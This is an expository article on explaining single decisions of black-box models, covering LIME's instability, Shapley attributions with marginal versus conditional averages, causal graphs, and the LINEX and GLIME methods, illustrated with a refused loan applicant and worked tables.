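# Explaining single decisions of black-box models without a causal graph

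## How one decision of a black-box model is explained, and what a causal graph would add

A local explanation explains one decision of a machine-learning model, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. Most local explanations are attributions, which give each input feature a signed number showing how strongly and in which direction it influenced that one output. Many attribution methods treat the model as a black box. They send it inputs and use only the outputs, so the same method works on a neural network, a random forest or a scoring service that a company sells by the query.

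Lending is the standard example. A woman applies for a loan at a bank whose model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. She earns €30,000 a year and rents her flat. The model gives her application 0.42, so the bank refuses. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would entitle her to a notice giving reasons. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act establishes a right to an explanation, though its interpretation is still under debate (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*). The bank itself may not know the reasons if its model combines hundreds of decision trees. But anyone who can query the model can change the application slightly, submit it again and see how the score changes.

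### LIME: from queries to coefficients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) turns that experiment into a fixed procedure. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) started from the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be almost linear near a single input. A simple formula fitted near that input, called a surrogate, can then approximate the model there. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

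For the refused applicant, LIME first makes neighbours, which are artificial applications that differ from hers. The public code for tabular data makes 5,000 by default. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) explain in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* that the program assumes a normal distribution for each feature, estimates its parameters from the data set, and draws each feature independently of the others. This random perturbation can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

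LIME then sends every neighbour to the model and stores the score. Since the neighbours lie all over the range of the data, it gives each one a weight that depends on its distance from the applicant:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is her application, $z$ is a neighbour, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A neighbour identical to her application has weight 1. The weight falls towards zero as distance grows, and faster when $\sigma$ is small.

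Last comes the fit. LIME looks for the linear surrogate $g$ that makes the weighted squared error

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, where $f$ is the black-box model, while using only a handful of features. Ribeiro and colleagues pick those features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then compute the coefficients of the survivors by least squares. These coefficients are the attributions. A coefficient of +0.03 on salary means that the surrogate's score rises by 0.03 for each unit of extra salary, where the unit is usually one standard deviation because the code rescales the features first.

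The surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the model's scores. Ribeiro and colleagues require fidelity only near the applicant, and they concede that if the model is highly nonlinear even there, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

By default, the tabular code cuts every numeric feature into four ranges at the quartiles, so the applicant sees an attribution for "salary between €24,000 and €33,000" rather than for salary itself. If users switch this off, the coefficient is an ordinary slope.

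### How one applicant gets opposite answers

Suppose the bank's model returns the following scores when only the salary on the form changes. The numbers are invented, but jagged scores like these are normal for models built from decision trees, because their scores jump at thresholds.

| Salary (thousand euros) | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

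If LIME draws only two neighbours for the woman who earns 30, and they are at 29 and 31, the fitted line rises by (0.47 − 0.40)/2 = 0.035 per thousand euros, and she concludes that her low salary counted against her. If a second run draws 28 and 32, the line falls by (0.46 − 0.41)/4 = 0.0125 per thousand, and she concludes that a lower salary would have helped. Another applicant, who earns 31 and is otherwise identical, gets a slope of −0.005 from neighbours at 30 and 32, and so receives the opposite advice about salary to what the woman received in her first run, although they earn only a thousand euros apart.

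In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) attribute such reversals to choices about how the method samples neighbours, how many it samples, and how it fits the surrogate. They consider random sampling the most serious problem because it can give similar people drastically different explanations.

Sampling more neighbours solves one part of the problem. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that as the number of neighbours grows, the coefficients settle at fixed values, for which they give an explicit formula. Two runs with enough neighbours will therefore agree. But nobody knows beforehand how many are enough, and each one requires a query, for which a commercial service may charge.

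Even without randomness, the kernel width can also change the sign of the slope. When LIME is given all five salaries in the table and a width of one thousand euros, the two nearest neighbours dominate and the slope is about +0.027. With a width of ten thousand, all five count almost equally and the slope is about −0.003. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect on a model trained on wine data, where a coefficient changed sign as they varied the width. They think the default width is reasonable, but *Green LIME* (2025) argues that a strongly curved model calls for a small width and that a user who cannot see the model's shape has little basis for choosing one. Many neighbours are also so far away that their weight is barely above zero, so the queries used on them are wasted.

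Binning also makes explanations unstable. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, under the default settings, any two applicants who fall into the same ranges on every feature get the same explanation, up to sampling noise. An applicant just across the boundary of a range can get a very different explanation, and the sign of a coefficient in it may change even if the model is linear. In one of their examples, with a linear model and an input near the middle of the data, going from four ranges to five pushed every coefficient of the explanation close to zero.

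The method of Ribeiro and colleagues is not always robust to sampling noise, although they called it "fairly robust" on the ground that distant neighbours carry little weight. *S-LIME* (2021) reports repeated runs on a breast-cancer data set, each with 1,000 neighbours and the lasso choosing five features. The selected features varied between runs, and even the top three came in different orders. The paper attributes this to the random sampling of neighbours and to the lasso, which makes spurious features more likely to be selected.

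The stability of LIME's explanations depends heavily on its settings. Visani and colleagues worked with 56,311 loan records pooled from Italian financial institutions and ran LIME ten times on one applicant whom the model had correctly rated a good payer. With well-chosen settings, the ten explanations agreed and made financial sense, with the credit bureau's score and the number of months with unpaid instalments as the leading features. With a poor kernel width and a poor penalty on the size of the coefficients, the explanations for the same applicant were totally different from one another. A user who runs LIME only once cannot tell whether the explanation is stable.

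### The Shapley value and the problem of missing features

The main alternative to LIME uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint profit among the players who earned it. Here the players are the features, and the profit is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. To calculate each feature's share, the method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected score, and averages those changes over all possible orders.

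Two features are enough to show the calculation. Take a simpler bank whose model scores low earners 0.30 and high earners 0.70 and ignores everything else. Its files hold ten people. Five earn little, of whom four rent and one owns a home; five earn well, of whom four own and one rents. The applicant earns little and rents. Write $v(S)$ for the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $s$ for salary and $h$ for housing, her Shapley value for salary is

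$$\phi_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(s)-v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(s,h)-v(h)\bigr]$$

where the two halves stand for the two possible orders. With $n$ features, the general formula gives the step from $S$ to $S$ plus the feature a weight of $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$.

When nothing about her is known, the expected score is the average over the ten people, 0.50. When her salary is known, it is 0.30, and also knowing her housing does not change it. The remaining term, $v(h)$, is the expected score when only her housing is known. The model cannot run with the salary field blank, so the method has to fill in a value, and there are two common ways to do this.

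The marginal average fills in the missing salary using all ten people, whatever their housing. That gives $v(h)$ = 0.50, so salary gets −0.20 and housing gets zero. The conditional average uses only people who share the known value, here the five renters. Four of them earn little, so $v(h)$ = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38. Salary then gets −0.14 and housing −0.06. Both pairs add up to the same shortfall of 0.20, but under the conditional average the applicant is told that renting lowered her score, although the model doesn't use housing.

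Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe the trade-off. Marginal averages show which features the model uses, but require querying it on unrealistic combinations, such as a body weight paired with an impossible body mass index. Conditional averages keep to plausible people, but spread credit over features that are merely correlated. They are also much harder to estimate, since few people in any data set match the applicant on several features at once. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the marginal average is right, while *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application.

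Lenders can turn these numbers into reasons for a refusal. The procedure in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) starts with an approved applicant and replaces their characteristics, one block at a time, with the refused applicant's. It averages each block's effect on the score over the possible orders of replacement, then repeats the process with other approved applicants. The block that accounts for most of the disadvantage is the leading candidate for the stated reason.

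An exact Shapley calculation needs every subset of features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, therefore includes approximations. One of them, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values with a weighted regression on sampled subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) derives KernelSHAP as the special case of LIME in which the weights follow a particular formula and the regression has no penalty.

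KernelSHAP also has sampling noise, though less than LIME in tests so far. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran both methods repeatedly on the same 120 people from a US census data set and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. The methods did not run the model equally often, however, since KernelSHAP averaged each of its 1,500 feature combinations over 40 background records while LIME used 5,000 neighbours. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, gave LIME and SHAP the same number of samples, ran each 50 times per input, and counted how many of the top features kept a clearly separated order. On a random forest, LIME did at least as well as SHAP for 36 per cent of the inputs in a heart-disease data set, 16 per cent in a mobile-phone data set, and none in the other two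 data sets.

A more stable explanation method may still disagree with a less stable one. In the credit-risk data of *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but owning a home outright ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose the woman at the simpler bank wonders how her housing affects her prospects, beyond her answers on the form. She cannot learn this from the ten records, because they show only that renting and low pay go together, not why.

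A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which, supplies the missing information. Suppose the arrow runs from salary to housing because people who earn more buy homes. Observing that someone rents is then evidence of low pay, and the average score among renters is 0.38, as before. If a decree instead moves all ten people into rented flats, that is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(housing = rent). Nobody's salary changes, so half of them still earn well and the average score stays at 0.50.

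If the arrow runs from home ownership to salary, perhaps because owners can borrow against their homes to retrain for better-paid work, the decree lowers salaries and the average score drops to 0.38. If instead wealthy parents account for both the high salaries and the homes, with no arrow between the two, the score again stays at 0.50. The same ten records fit all three diagrams. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with four graphs over two features that produce identical data but require different explanations.

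A causal graph can also reveal influence that querying the model misses. Suppose the bank's model uses only housing, scoring renters 0.30 and owners 0.70. Changing the salary on the form doesn't change the score, so a marginal average gives salary an attribution of zero. But if a low salary makes renting more likely, do(salary = low) lowers the expected score from 0.50 to 0.38. Heskes and colleagues call this an indirect effect. In practice, according to Chen and colleagues, the causal graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

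### Three positions on what an explanation needs

Dhurandhar and colleagues hold that one can separate trustworthy attributions from accidental ones using only queries to the model. Their method, LINEX, compares several samples of neighbours and favours stable features, whose attributions keep the same sign and roughly the same size across samples.

Heskes and colleagues argue that an explanation should reflect both how the model uses the features and how the features influence one another in the world. Such an explanation requires at least a partial causal graph, which graph-based methods take as input along with the model.

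Günther and colleagues doubt that readers can learn much about a complex model from a local explanation produced by any of the common methods. They think such an explanation is informative only if the reader also knows something about the model, such as that it is simple or changes slowly, or if the explanation comes with an assurance that it holds throughout a region around the applicant.

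## The case for finding stable features by queries alone

Dhurandhar and colleagues designed LINEX (Locally Invariant Explanations) for people who can only query the model, such as a debt adviser helping the refused applicant or a firm that buys scores from another company. These users rarely have a causal graph or a generator of realistic neighbours, but they need advice that also holds for similar applicants.

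### What queries cost

Drawing more neighbours would steady LIME, but Dhurandhar and colleagues object to the bill for the extra queries.

Language models have strengthened this objection. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) had language models judge, among other things, whether borrowers would repay their loans, and computed SHAP values for the answers. Each borrower had 21 features. Even with only four random orders of the features and five background records, one explanation took about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls to the model. At that rate, a lender explaining 1,000 refusals would need about 440,000 calls.

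Explaining a long text can take even more queries. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of about 15 sentences. Every subset of the sentences is a possible neighbour, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 neighbours, so the paper caps LIME at 1,000 queries per prompt, and a typical prompt uses them all. Its own method uses 20,000 queries to train a substitute model and none afterwards, so it needs fewer queries than LIME when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) sends a single query to the closed model and does the rest with a smaller open one. Both methods save queries by taking the attributions from a substitute, which may not behave like the model that made the decision.

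Reusing explanations can also save queries. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the largest box of feature values around an applicant in which her explanation keeps a required fidelity. The method queries points inside a trial box, enlarges the box if the explanation is accurate enough at all of them, and shrinks it otherwise. The risk of approving a box that contains a point where the explanation clearly falls short decreases exponentially with the number of queries. Anyone whose features lie inside the box can then receive the same explanation. The search itself uses queries, so it saves them overall only if enough other applicants fall inside the box.

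LINEX keeps the number of queries the same but changes how the model's outputs are used. This matters most when few queries are allowed. In their main tests, Dhurandhar and colleagues allowed 10 to 500 neighbours per explanation, compared with LIME's default of 5,000.

### What an outsider does not have

Methods meant to give causal explanations need at least a partial causal graph or access to the inside of the model, and an adviser who sees only the model's scores has neither.

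Realistic neighbours are also hard to obtain, because someone has to train a generator on data like the model's. For clothing images, training took up to an hour on one graphics processor. For a US survey of medical spending, Dhurandhar and colleagues used no generator, because all 32 features were categorical and the generators available to them handle such features badly. Loan applications also contain many categorical features, such as housing status and occupation.

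One advantage of working from outputs alone is that LINEX explains two models identically if they return the same score for every possible input, provided it uses the same neighbours. A bank could rewrite its software without changing an applicant's explanation, as long as all the scores stayed the same.

### Advice that changes sign

Dhurandhar and colleagues think it makes little sense to give two very similar applicants opposite advice, as in the salary example, so they look at the sign of an attribution separately from its size. If a coefficient changes from 0.03 to 0.05, the direction of the advice stays the same, but if it changes from 0.03 to −0.01, the advice reverses.

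They propose a measure for this, unidirectionality. Take $m$ attributions for each of $d$ features, either from several neighbourhoods of one person or from several similar people. Then

$$\Upsilon = \frac{1}{md}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{m}\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(w_j^{(i)}\bigr)\right|$$

where $w_j^{(i)}$ is the $j$-th attribution of feature $i$ and sgn is +1 or −1 according to its sign. The value is 1 if no feature ever changes sign and 0 if every feature is positive exactly as often as it is negative. The invented salary scores from the bank gave slopes of 0.035 and −0.0125 for the refused applicant and −0.005 for the man who earns a thousand euros more. The signs add up to −1, so the unidirectionality of salary is 1/3.

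Under this formula, a feature that receives no weight in any explanation scores as badly as one whose sign flips half the time, because the sign of zero is normally zero. A method that deletes unreliable features, as LINEX does, therefore doesn't raise its score by doing so.

Dhurandhar and colleagues cite a survey, which Dhurandhar helped to write, that suggests people who use explanations care about stability. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with financial investments to rate twelve qualities of an explanation on a five-point scale. Stability, described as consistency across similar cases, came fourth overall, behind faithfulness to the model, openness about the explanation's limits, and communication of uncertainty. It came first, at 4.27, for people who want to learn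 about a domain from the model, and seventh, at 3.88, for people who want help with a decision. Liao and colleagues point out that stability and faithfulness can conflict when the model's own decisions are unstable.

The bank's jagged scores are such a case. An explanation that reproduces every jump is faithful, but it will reverse from one applicant to the next. Dhurandhar and colleagues would rather omit a feature than report a direction that holds for only part of the neighbourhood.

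### How the algorithm works

LINEX starts from a base set of neighbours, which it can make by adding random noise to the applicant's features, as LIME does. It then makes $k$ environments from the base set, and the standard method is the bootstrap. To build an environment of 500 neighbours from a base set of 500, the program draws a neighbour at random 500 times, putting it back each time, so some neighbours appear more than once and others not at all. Making environments requires no further queries because all the scores are already known. A user with realistic neighbours can put those in the base set instead, and Dhurandhar and colleagues also suggest dividing a larger sample by clustering.

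LIME would fit one linear surrogate to the whole base set. LINEX gives every environment its own vector of coefficients, one per feature, and uses the sum of these vectors as the surrogate. All the vectors start at zero. The program then goes through the environments in turn. For environment $i$, it adds up the current vectors of the others, which gives $\tilde w_{-i}$, and works out how far the resulting predictions are from the model's scores in environment $i$. It fits a new vector to this residual:

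$$\tilde w_i=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{\tilde x\in \xi_i(x)}\bigl(f(\tilde x)-\tilde w_{-i}^{\top}\tilde x-w^{\top}\tilde x\bigr)^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \tilde w_{-i}+w\rVert_1\le t \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert w\rVert_\infty\le\gamma$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model and $\xi_i(x)$ is the set of neighbours in environment $i$.

The first constraint limits the $\ell_1$ norm, or sum of absolute values, of the coefficients totaled over all environments. Like the lasso in LIME, it keeps the explanation short. The second constraint limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute value in a vector, so each environment's coefficients must stay between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. This limit lets LINEX handle disagreement between environments differently than averaging would.

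After each full round, the program checks how far each vector has moved. It stops when the largest move is smaller than a preset tolerance and returns the sum of the vectors as the explanation.

The idea of looking for what several environments share comes from invariant risk minimization, a way of training models to rely on relations that hold across several data sets. The turn-taking comes from game theory. Each environment is a player, its vector is its move, and its payoff is minus its squared error. The procedure aims for a Nash equilibrium, a set of moves in which no player can do better by changing its own move while the others keep theirs. In symbols, the moves $s^\dagger$ are an equilibrium if

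$$u_i(s_i^\dagger,s_{-i}^\dagger)\ \ge\ u_i(s,s_{-i}^\dagger)$$

for every player $i$ and every move $s$ open to that player, where $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $s_{-i}^\dagger$ are the moves of the others. A theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1952 guarantees an equilibrium for games like this one, in which the permitted moves are bounded and the payoffs have a suitable shape.

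### Two features worked by hand

With a single feature, one can work out every turn by hand. The two environments are A and B, and each one's optimum is the coefficient that an ordinary least-squares fit would find in it. On each environment's turn, the program picks the coefficient that would bring the sum to that environment's optimum, and cuts it back if it exceeds $\gamma$. In this example, $\gamma = 1$.

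Suppose that both environments find a positive slope but disagree about its size. The optimum is 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B.

| Turn | Environment | Coefficient needed | Coefficient after the limit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | A | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | A | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
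| 6 | B | 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

For four turns, the sum alternates between the two optima. On turn 5, A would need 1.4 to raise the sum back to 0.6, but the limit keeps A at 1.0. B already has the sum it fits best, so nothing changes after that and the attribution is 0.2. An equal-weight average would have given 0.4.

Now suppose that the environments disagree about the direction, with an optimum of 0.5 in A and −0.3 in B.

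| Turn | Environment | Coefficient needed | Coefficient after the limit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | A | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | −0.3 − 1.0 = −1.3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | B | −0.3 − 1.0 = −1.3 | −1.0 | 0 |

A fits its data better with a higher sum and B with a lower one, so their coefficients end at opposite limits and cancel. The attribution is zero, whereas an equal-weight average would have given 0.1 and led a reader to think the feature was a mild advantage.

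Without the limit, the second game would never end. The coefficients would run 0.5, −0.8, 1.3, −1.6, 2.1 and so on, while the sum alternated between 0.5 and −0.3. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020) proved in *Linear Regression Games* that an unlimited game of this type has no equilibrium if the two optima differ.

The refused applicant's salary is a feature of the second kind. If the neighbours from her two LIME runs form the two environments, the slopes for salary have opposite signs and LINEX gives it an attribution of zero. She no longer gets contradictory advice about her salary, but she gets no advice about it either. The model still uses salary, so it would be a mistake to read the zero as meaning that the bank ignores it.

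### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Theorem 1 in the LINEX paper states the rule behind both tables. Let $w^*_{1j}$ and $w^*_{2j}$ be the optima for feature $j$ in two environments. Then the algorithm returns

$$w_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } w^*_{1j} \text{ and } w^*_{2j} \text{ have opposite signs}\\[4pt] \text{whichever of the two is nearer zero} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A feature therefore gets a large attribution only if the model's score responds to it strongly and in the same direction in both environments. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the second line a reserved estimate, which keeps people from relying too much on a feature whose strength is uncertain.

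One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the neighbours' features are independent of each other within each environment. Each feature then has its own game, as in the tables. LIME-style random noise satisfies this assumption, at least on average over many neighbours. Neighbours that resemble actual applicants generally violate it, because salary and housing are correlated in real data, so the theorem does not cover them.

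The proof also needs a condition that the LINEX paper does not list among its assumptions. In the corresponding proof for their earlier game, Ahuja and colleagues require either every feature to average zero or the fit to include an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. The features of neighbours scattered around an applicant average to her own values, not to zero, so without an intercept the features would affect each other's coefficients even if they were independent.

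The other stated assumption is $t \ge \gamma d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With $\gamma = 1$ and ten features, $t$ must be at least 10. The limit on the total then never matters, so the proof can isolate the effect of $\gamma$. But a limit that loose does not shorten the explanation. For the medical survey, Dhurandhar and colleagues reduced 32 features to five per explanation, and the theorem does not cover how the algorithm behaves when it has to remove that many.

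When the assumptions hold, the game is unnecessary. One could fit each environment separately by least squares, compare the two coefficients of each feature, and keep either zero or the smaller one. Taking turns makes a difference only in cases the theorem doesn't cover, where features are correlated or the limit on the total is tight, and the evidence for LINEX in those cases has to come from tests.

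### Choosing the limit

If LINEX had a setting that could change its explanations, as LIME's kernel width can, it would have the same problem as LIME. Dhurandhar and colleagues choose $\gamma$ by a fixed rule. They run an ordinary LIME fit in each environment and take the largest absolute coefficient from either fit, so $\gamma$ is at least as large as every optimum.

The choice of the limit $\gamma$ doesn't affect the result within wide bounds. If the optima have opposite signs, any positive $\gamma$ leads to zero because the two coefficients cancel. If they have the same sign, a higher limit only adds turns. In the first table, $\gamma = 2$ would still give 0.2, but the coefficients would keep changing for five rounds instead of two.

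A lower limit is also harmless as long as the two coefficients can still add up to the smaller optimum. With $\gamma = 0.15$ in the first table, A stays at 0.15, B adds 0.05, and the sum is still 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.08$, both coefficients stop at 0.08 and the sum is only 0.16. The threshold is therefore half the smaller optimum. The paper's supplement gives a stricter threshold, the smaller optimum itself, but the paper's own experiment supports half. For one flower in the iris data, a set of petal and sepal measurements, the rule set $\gamma$ at 0.329. Raising $\gamma$, or lowering it as far as 0.165, almost exactly half, changed none of the four attributions. Below that, they shrank smoothly.

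### More than two environments

With three or more environments, LINEX follows a different rule, and it is not always more cautious than an average.

Suppose there are three environments with optima of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, and $\gamma$ is again 1. The coefficient of the first environment rises to 1 and that of the third falls to −1. These cancel, so the second environment can set the sum to its own optimum, and the attribution is 0.4. In general, an odd number of environments gives the median of the optima. With only the environments at 0.5 and −0.3, the attribution would be zero, so a single environment with the opposite sign would remove the feature. Adding the environment at 0.4 brings the feature back with an attribution of 0.4, which is twice the average of the three optima.

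When the number of optima is even, the middle two determine the attribution by the same rule as in Theorem 1. Optima of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3 have 0.4 and 0.1 in the middle, so the attribution is 0.1. If the 0.1 were −0.1, the middle two would have opposite signs and the attribution would be zero. When the middle two have the same sign, the supplement describes the result as the numerically lower value, which is correct only for positive numbers. For −0.1 and −0.4, the turns end at −0.1, the value nearer zero.

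The number of environments therefore determines how much disagreement is needed to remove a feature. With two, one sample whose slope has the opposite sign is enough. With five, at least three would need slopes of the opposite sign to reverse the attribution's sign, and fewer would only shift its value. If the environments are bootstrap samples, using many of them also brings LINEX closer to LIME, at least under the theorem's assumptions. The median of many bootstrap slopes is close to the slope of the base set, which LIME uses as its attribution. Dhurandhar and colleagues used two environments in their main tests.

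### A surface with a cliff

In the supplement, Dhurandhar and colleagues apply the algorithm to an artificial model with two inputs, $x$ and $y$. The score rises gently as $y$ grows. As $x$ grows, the score stays flat, then rises steeply, then falls slowly. The point to explain is $x = 1$, $y = 0$, near the top of the steep rise. A small step in $x$ can raise or lower the score depending on its direction and length, so they argue that advice based on a straight line should leave out $x$ and keep $y$, whose effect is the same everywhere.

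The two environments drawn around the point have variances of 0.5 and 2, so the second reaches further out.

| Fit | Attribution of $x$ | Attribution of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| One environment alone | −0.033 | 0.098 |
| The other environment alone | 0.084 | 0.102 |
| Both pooled in one fit | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| LINEX | 0.0 | 0.093 |
| Theorem 1 | 0 | 0.098 |

The pooled fit gives $x$ a positive attribution of 0.029, about a third of $y$'s, and so hides that the sign of $x$'s attribution differs between environments. LINEX removes $x$ and keeps $y$, as the theorem predicts.

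The attribution of $y$ is 0.093 instead of 0.098, and the supplement contains no explanation. If $x$ and $y$ had been perfectly uncorrelated in both samples, the pooled attribution of $y$ would have to lie between 0.098 and 0.102. It is 0.095, so the two inputs were most likely slightly correlated by chance, as they are in any finite sample. In that case, forcing $x$ to zero also changes the best coefficient for $y$. The discrepancy is small here, with only two inputs and a smooth surface. With 32 features and a few hundred neighbours, there are more chance correlations, and the theorem's predictions are less accurate.

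In a second artificial example, the signs agree. The model assigns high probability to one class inside a strip and low probability outside it, and only $x$ determines whether a point lies in the strip. Near the edges, LIME's attribution for $x$ changes considerably when the user raises the kernel width from 1 to 2. LINEX, with one environment for each width, picks the smaller attribution and still identifies $x$ as the feature that matters.

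In both examples, the environments give different results because they differ in width. Using environments of different widths would also solve the applicant's problem with kernel widths. The narrow and wide kernels gave slopes of opposite sign for her salary, so LINEX with one environment of each width would drop salary.

Bootstrap samples, the standard choice, are a weaker test because they come from the same base set and have the same width, so they differ only by chance. On the surface with the cliff, two large bootstrap samples of the pooled neighbours would both give $x$ a slope near 0.029, and LINEX would return roughly that instead of zero. The slope would depend little on which neighbours the program drew, but it would still depend on how far out they lie.

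Two bootstrap samples also filter out pure noise only weakly. If the model ignores a feature, any slope in the base set comes from sampling error. Both bootstrap samples share this error, and each adds its own. If these errors are roughly normal and of equal size, the two slopes have opposite signs in one third of cases. In the other two thirds, the feature keeps a small attribution unless the limit $t$ removes it. LINEX still improves on LIME here, since it reports the smaller of the two slopes. A user who wants to know whether a feature's direction holds over a wider region has to design the environments to test this, for example by varying their width.

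### What LINEX costs to run

LINEX needs exactly as many queries as LIME, because every environment reuses neighbours that the model has already scored, but it takes longer to run. With two environments, Dhurandhar and colleagues measured about two and a half times the running time of LIME. Explaining 30 flowers from the iris data took 2.5 seconds instead of 1, and explaining 500 records from the medical survey took 47 seconds instead of 18. Averaging LIME's attributions over the same two environments took 2.3 and 40 seconds, so most of the extra time comes from fitting more than once rather than from the game.

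LINEX adds about 0.06 seconds per medical record. The models in these tests were random forests, which answer quickly. With a remote language model that takes a second or more per call, waiting for a few hundred answers takes much longer than the fitting. Each turn within an explanation has to wait for the previous one, but different people's explanations are independent, so a bank with thousands of refusals to explain can compute them in parallel.

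## Other ways to get stable features without a causal graph

LINEX takes the neighbours as given and changes how the surrogate combines them. Other graph-free methods generate the neighbours differently, fit a different kind of surrogate, or give explanations that aren't coefficients. A few train a single explainer on many people's data.

Their developers test stability in different ways. Most rerun a method on the same person and count how many of the top features recur. Others first add a little noise to the person's data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) also measures regularity, the average similarity between one person's explanation and those of the nearest real people in the data. A method can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a method without randomness gives the refused applicant the same answer every time, but may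 still give the opposite advice to the man who earns a thousand euros more.

### Drawing neighbours where they count

Averaging several runs of LIME is the simplest remedy, but random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many queries. *S-LIME* instead adds neighbours until a statistical test indicates that another run would pick the same features. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) object in *GLIME* that this takes much more computing time, and they attribute part of LIME's instability to a cause that adding neighbours barely affects.

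Their main case is images. LIME divides a picture into regions and hides each one with probability one half, replacing it with a reference such as plain black. It then gives the altered picture a weight that falls as more regions are hidden. At the default kernel width of 0.25, the formula in *GLIME* gives a picture with $h$ hidden regions a weight of $e^{-16h}$. One hidden region reduces the weight to about $10^{-7}$, and ten reduce it to about $10^{-70}$. If the picture has 20 regions, only about two in 100,000 altered pictures hide fewer than two regions, so even a run with 16,384 altered pictures will probably include no such picture.

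With such tiny weights, the squared error adds little to the loss, so the penalty that LIME's image version puts on large coefficients dominates the fit. This penalty pushes every attribution towards zero, and the small differences that remain depend on which neighbours LIME happened to sample.

GLIME moves the weight into the sampling. If $P$ is LIME's sampling distribution and $\pi$ its weight, GLIME draws neighbours from

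$$\tilde P(z)=\frac{\pi(z)\,P(z)}{\sum_{t}\pi(t)\,P(t)}$$

and lets each one count equally. For pictures, this means keeping each region independently with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. At a width of 1, GLIME hides about 27 per cent of the regions, and at 0.5 about 2 per cent. With unlimited neighbours, both methods arrive at the same attributions.

Tan and colleagues proved upper bounds on the number of neighbours needed for a given accuracy. For $d$ regions, the bound grows with $d^9\,2^{8d}e^{8/\sigma^2}$ for LIME and with $d^5e^{4/\sigma^2}$ for GLIME. With 20 regions, LIME's bound contains a factor of $2^{160}$ that GLIME's lacks. But the bounds may be far higher than the number actually needed, so they alone do not prove that LIME needs more neighbours.

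Tan and colleagues' experiments test stability more directly. They took one photograph from each of 100 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, explained each photograph with ten random seeds, and compared the 20 most important regions. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of regions that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. At the default width, LIME stayed near 0.4 even with more than 2,000 neighbours, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 regions. GLIME became stable with 200 to 400 neighbours.

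This result at the default width may make GLIME look better than it is. With a width of 0.25, the formula above gives a given region about a one in nine million chance of being hidden in each draw, so 400 neighbours would almost certainly all be copies of the original picture. Runs on identical data agree perfectly but provide no information about the regions. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the larger widths are better evidence, and GLIME needed fewer neighbours than LIME at those widths too.

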